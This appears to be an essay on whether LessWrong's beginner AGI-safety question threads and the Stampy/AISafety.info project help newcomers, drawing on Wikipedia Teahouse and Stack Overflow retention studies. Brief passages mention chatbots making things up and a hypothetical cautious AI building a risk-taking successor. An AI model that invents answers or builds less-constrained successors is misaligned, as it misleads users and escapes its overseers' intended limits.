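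The team warns that the chatbot will sometimes make things up, and advises users to check the sources when in doubt. The advice is sound for someone who can follow the sources, but a beginner may be using the chatbot because those articles were too hard, and might not know when to doubt a fluent summary. In *AI Safety Chatbot*, the developers ask users to report topics on which it makes things up and to suggest sources to add or remove. They also offer the whole collection as a free download, so other people can build on it even if Stampy closes.

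Stampy may close. *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal that was online by February 2026, opens "Stampy is about to die." The team had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 and was working with a skeleton crew. It was committed to finishing a video with Miles and a better chatbot that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would be happy with. More money would pay for further articles, translations, short videos and outreach events. The team wanted to raise $40,000, which it said would last three to four months. That estimate roughly fits the old rate of spending, since $40,000 would last more than six months at the reduced rate.

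The project had not shut down by the spring of 2026. In April, AISafety.com, a separate directory of resources for the field, still listed AISafety.info under *Volunteer projects* as looking for volunteers. It also listed Miles's Discord server as "very active". The donation page showed $375 raised for the appeal in February and a total of $395 by May, enough to pay for about two days at the reduced rate.

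## Do the threads help newcomers?

A thread could help newcomers by drawing out questions they would otherwise have kept to themselves, getting them correct answers that they understand, and making them more likely to stay and perhaps contribute. The comment totals are only weak evidence that newcomers ask more questions, and they don't measure the other benefits. The text of a thread shows which questions got replies, but it shows whether an asker understood the answer only if they wrote back, and it doesn't show what they did in the following months.

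### Fourteen questions from May 2023

The May 2023 thread, *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, had 14 top-level questions, counting a comment with several questions as one. Twelve got at least one reply, and two askers said thanks for an answer. This hand count is based on an archived copy without usernames, so it isn't always certain who was thanking whom. The thread is also only one of eight and may not be typical.

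The other ten people who got replies may have been satisfied and moved on. Of the two who gave thanks, one wrote "Thanks! This makes sense" and then disputed part of the answer, and the other asked a harder question. These follow-ups are better evidence of understanding than the thanks, because people can easily thank someone for an answer they have misread. Nobody answered two of the questions, including a very basic one about where the term "AI alignment" came from and how it differs from "value alignment".

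Some replies were clear and correct. One asker wanted to know whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, could become AGI if people used it for long enough. The answerer explained that it couldn't, because GPT-4 does not learn from being used. The answerer expected that even a version continually trained on new data would stay weak at predicting parts of the physical world that people rarely write about.

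Another reply contained a slip. Someone had proposed making an AI averse to risk, and the answerer warned that a cautious AI might still build a successor that takes risks. To show how, the answerer imagined a casino button that wins a dollar 60 percent of the time and loses a dollar 40 percent of the time. A cautious gambler might refuse to press it once but accept another button that presses it 100 times, which the answerer said would yield about $20 with a standard deviation of $5. The $20 is right, but the standard deviation in dollars is

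√(100 × (1 − 0.2²)) ≈ 9.8

where 0.2 is the average gain per press and 1 is the average squared gain. The argument survives, because 100 presses would still lose money only about 2 percent of the time. However, nobody in the exchange corrected the figure, and a beginner has a much better chance of checking arithmetic than of checking a claim about superintelligence.

Not everyone who asked a question was a newcomer. One person had read a technical paper on when a mathematician may presume that two things are independent. They had thought of an estimator that seemed "too good to be true" and wanted help finding the mistake. In Englander's *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*, a machine learning engineer with a doctorate asked how to contribute without starting their career over. People suggested a course on AGI safety and two organizations that give career advice. This help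 was useful, but much of the activity in a busy thread may come from people who already know a lot.

A reply also doesn't necessarily settle a question. In another thread called *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, a user decided to repeat every question that had not yet received "a satisfactory answer".

Stampy's figures are even weaker evidence of understanding. When a reader of AISafety.info's 2023 funding proposal asked about engagement, Steven Kaas reported 15,000 unique visitors in the past 30 days and warned that this wasn't much of a guide to the longer term. Elsewhere the team reported about 20,000 a month across its web addresses. These counts don't distinguish someone who read twenty answers from someone who closed the page at once. The reader also asked how long visitors stayed, who they were and how the site helped them, but Kaas had no numbers for that.

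### Invitations to the Teahouse

Researchers have run experiments on newcomers in other communities. None of these tested a stupid questions thread, but several measured whether newcomers stayed.

The closest parallel is the Teahouse, a forum on the English Wikipedia where experienced editors give new ones prompt and polite answers. It opened in February 2012. A program called HostBot leaves invitations on promising newcomers' user pages. Early studies compared invited people who visited with invited people who didn't. This was weak evidence of whether the Teahouse helped, because the visitors were probably more motivated to begin with.

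Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015) describes a better test. Over 71 days from October 2014, researchers gathered 14,766 people who had registered within the previous two days and made at least five edits, excluding anyone with a block or a serious warning. They randomly held back 50 people a day as a control group, which left 3,092 after screening, and HostBot invited the other 11,674 to the Teahouse. They then compared everyone invited with everyone held back, whether or not the invited people visited, so the keenness of those who chose to visit could not explain a difference.

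In the preliminary results, invited editors were more likely to make an edit three to four weeks after registering (p = 0.048) and to make at least five edits between two and six months after (p = 0.031). Both differences were a little over 10 percent in relative terms, so if 100 of every 1,000 uninvited editors stayed, about 110 of every 1,000 invited ones would. *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention* (Morgan and Halfaker, 2018) reported that invitations raised short-term and long-term retention among both more active and less active newcomers.

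The result may be a fluke. Bayer (2021), in *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention*, describes a trial on the French Wikipedia whose researchers suspect a false positive, because the Teahouse study made several comparisons. The preliminary analysis planned six: one or more edits, and five or more edits, in each of three periods. If an invitation did nothing and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

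1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

The tests overlap, which lowers the chance of at least one false positive, but neither published p-value is below 0.008, the threshold under a strict correction for six tests. Meta-Wiki's researchers anticipated this objection, writing that their other comparisons pointed in the same direction. That agreement adds less support than it seems to, because an editor who stays for months counts as a success in several of the tests.

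The French trial covered 57,084 new accounts. Automated welcome messages had no significant effect on whether people came back to edit or how long they spent contributing, and adding an offer of help from a human mentor made no difference. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, which makes the result easier to trust. The trial suggests that a friendly message does little alone, but it doesn't directly contradict the Teahouse study, because the researchers did not invite anyone to a question forum.

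Even if the Teahouse effect is real, only part of it carries over to LessWrong. HostBot invited newcomers to the Teahouse, while newcomers to LessWrong had to notice the threads themselves. Retention also matters more to Wikipedia, which needs editors. A person who asks one question about AI risk, understands the answer and never returns has still received what the thread offered.

### What kind of answer keeps people

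Zhou, Sun and Terveen (2024), in *Investigating Social Interaction Factors for Newcomer Retention in Wikipedia Teahouse*, analyzed 16,007 Teahouse exchanges and counted an editor as gone after 90 days without activity. Each additional 1.67 links to Wikipedia policies in the first answer (one standard deviation) went with a 10.9 percent higher risk of leaving. The increase compounds, so five extra links would go with a risk about 36 percent higher. An extra 66 words in the first answer went with a 5.5 percent lower risk.

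This fits Englander's preference for explanations over bare links better than it fits Miles's advice to link to Stampy. However, Zhou and colleagues did not assign answers at random. An editor who gets many policy links has often broken several rules, and may leave for that reason. The longer answers could likewise have gone to people who asked more serious questions. A link to an explanation of AI risk is also less of a rebuke than a link to a policy.

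Newcomers can enjoy help that doesn't change what they do. Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* reports a randomized trial of a tutorial built as a game. Users loved the tutorial, but it didn't increase their contributions. Stupid questions threads could likewise leave askers grateful without making them participate more.

On Wikipedia, giving newcomers something to do seems to have helped more. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes a controlled experiment on 27 non-English Wikipedias. The homepage gave each newcomer a mentor to ask, help pages, and a list of articles that needed easy edits, and it produced modest gains. Bayer reports that an early version without the list apparently did not improve retention, but that adding the list did. Stampy's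 volunteers similarly invited people in the threads to write and edit FAQ answers. Nobody has published how many askers did so, at least not in the threads.

### Mentors on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, has a harsher reputation than Wikipedia's Teahouse. Stack Overflow (2018) apologized to its users and admitted that many developers found the site intimidating. Newcomers got condescending comments for not saying what they had tried, or downvotes without explanation.

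Ford, Lustig and colleagues tested a remedy in *We Don't Do That Here*, published the same year. Some novices who were about to post a question could first take their draft to a private chat room, where volunteer mentors suggested improvements but were meant to leave the answering to the site's users. Mentored questions scored 50 percent higher on average than other novices' questions.

Ford's fuller account, *Identity-Based Signals and E-Mentorship to Support Engagement in Online Programming Communities*, reports that over 33 days, 71,068 novices saw the offer, 520 entered a chat room, and 271 talked to a mentor and went on to post a question. Of the mentored questions, 25 percent ended with a positive score and 25 percent with a negative one, compared with 18 and 30 percent of the unmentored questions. Most of the 26 novices who answered a survey rated the help as very useful.

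Ford compared people who accepted help with people who declined it, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who accepts. The score also measures how regulars received a question, and mentors could raise it by teaching local customs. They told novices to format their code, write a clearer title and delete "thank you", which Stack Overflow users regard as clutter. The AI safety threads instead relaxed the forum's expectations, so the trial can't show that relaxing them works.

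The low acceptance rate is the finding that best applies to stupid questions threads. Fewer than 1 percent of those offered a chat room entered one, although the offer appeared just as they were asking a question. Some who did were clearly nervous. One novice thanked a mentor and added, "I hope this time people won't attack me."

### Finding the thread and paying for the answers

If so few people take help that appears on their screen, a thread that newcomers have to find will reach even fewer. The people who most need basic information are the least likely to know where a forum keeps it. *The 101 Space You Will Always Have With You* (Screwtape, 2023) argues that any community that keeps adding people must either keep teaching its basics or accept that members will know them only by accident or because of who happens to join. Screwtape had met people at LessWrong meetups who did not know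 Bayes's theorem. On this view, the AI safety series was still needed in July 2023, because newcomers kept arriving.

Screwtape thinks LessWrong already solves most of the problem with a pinned open thread, a New User's Guide and a selection of highlights from the Sequences. A pinned thread is easier to find than one that has moved down the front page. The guide saves regulars from repeating some answers, and newcomers can use the thread to ask follow-up questions that the guide doesn't cover. In the discussion of the essay, another user wanted an introduction that starts with one paragraph, then expands to one screen, then to a full article. An ordinary open thread still lacks an explicit promise that nobody will mock a basic question or demand that the asker search first.

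That promise may also suggest that basic questions are unwelcome everywhere else. Warncke-Wang and colleagues describe the Teahouse as "only a tiny corner of a vast community". In the May 2023 thread, one asker apologized in case their questions were too speculative, and another worried about being too niche. They may just have been polite, but even there they seemed unsure what they could ask. But Englander was already holding questions back in ordinary comment sections before there was an AI safety thread, so abolishing the thread would not have made those sections friendlier. The separate space does harm mainly if regulars use it as a reason to send basic questions away.

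Novices also have trouble ranking answers that conflict, as the answers about utility maximizers did. One asker in May 2023 welcomed conflicting answers, even "directly contradictory" ones. When researchers disagree, conflicting answers are more accurate than a single confident one. But a novice still can't tell whether two answerers disagree because the field does or because one of them has made a mistake. Karma is only a rough guide, because it shows what readers liked.

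The people who answer questions do most of the work. Eric Raymond's well-known essay "How To Ask Questions The Smart Way" argues that programmers who want free help should search and experiment first, and show that they have done so. This preparation can help the asker too. Joel on Software's *Strange and maddening rules* (2018) discusses a checklist that includes reducing the problem to a short but complete program, which makes askers try what an experienced programmer would have tried. Some novices in Ford's trial solved their problems while working on the question with a mentor. Preparation beyond a quick search probably helps less when someone doesn't understand a term in an essay on AI risk, because they have no program to shorten.

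Such guides also fail to reach many of the people they are meant for. As Joel on Software points out, someone with an urgent problem may never find the checklist or may not have time for it. Atwood, who co-founded Stack Overflow, wondered in *Don't Ask Us Questions, We'll Just Ignore You* who a guide to asking questions is for if its intended audience will probably never see it. Enforcing the rules can also put askers off. Skeet (2018), in *Stack Overflow Culture*, imagines closing a question as a duplicate after the asker has spent ten minutes improving it. The asker has arguably learned to search first, but may decide that the site is full of "traffic cop" moderators, even if Skeet was polite throughout.

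Turning newcomers away can do a community more harm than answering them. Warncke-Wang and colleagues cite research in which the English Wikipedia's decline after 2007 coincided with more frequent rejection of newcomers' good-faith edits, and a later study that found similar patterns on 740 other wikis. These are correlations, and rejecting an edit is different from leaving a question unanswered. A thread makes it easier to be patient with newcomers, because only people who choose to open it have to read basic questions, and one public answer can serve many readers. In May 2023, volunteers replied to 12 of 14 questions.

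### Asking a chatbot instead

General-purpose chatbots let people ask questions without an audience. Someone afraid of looking stupid doesn't have to worry about karma or due diligence, and can write "I still don't get it" as many times as necessary. A chatbot would now reply within seconds to the question about the origin of "AI alignment", which nobody answered in May 2023.

General-purpose chatbots can make things up, just as Stampy's chatbot can. People in threads make mistakes too, but other users can object, as they did when someone claimed that every machine learning system is a utility maximizer. In a private conversation with a chatbot, only the asker can object, and they may not know enough to notice a mistake.

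A chatbot can set the reader a problem and check the solution, which the threads didn't do. This could expose a double illusion of transparency, but a reader who feels sure they have understood may not think to ask for a test.

In Ford's trial, some novices took part only after confirming that their mentor was a person. Ford thought human mentors were better than bots at working patiently through questions from people with limited English. Current chatbots can do that well, so human mentors have largely lost this advantage.

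People can also use a chatbot to revise their own answers. In May 2023, one answerer ran a paragraph about intelligence through ChatGPT and posted the result, but said it felt too long. Zhou and colleagues suggest a tool that would make a Teahouse host's draft more positive, conversational and informative. The host could still check the answer, and the exchange would stay public.

A question asked in private can't reassure other newcomers stuck on the same point. Someone who wrote a confusing essay doesn't learn where readers got lost, and the editors of a FAQ don't find out that an answer is missing. The Christian user who commented on Stampy's draft about secular worldviews would never have seen the question if the asker had gone to a chatbot instead.
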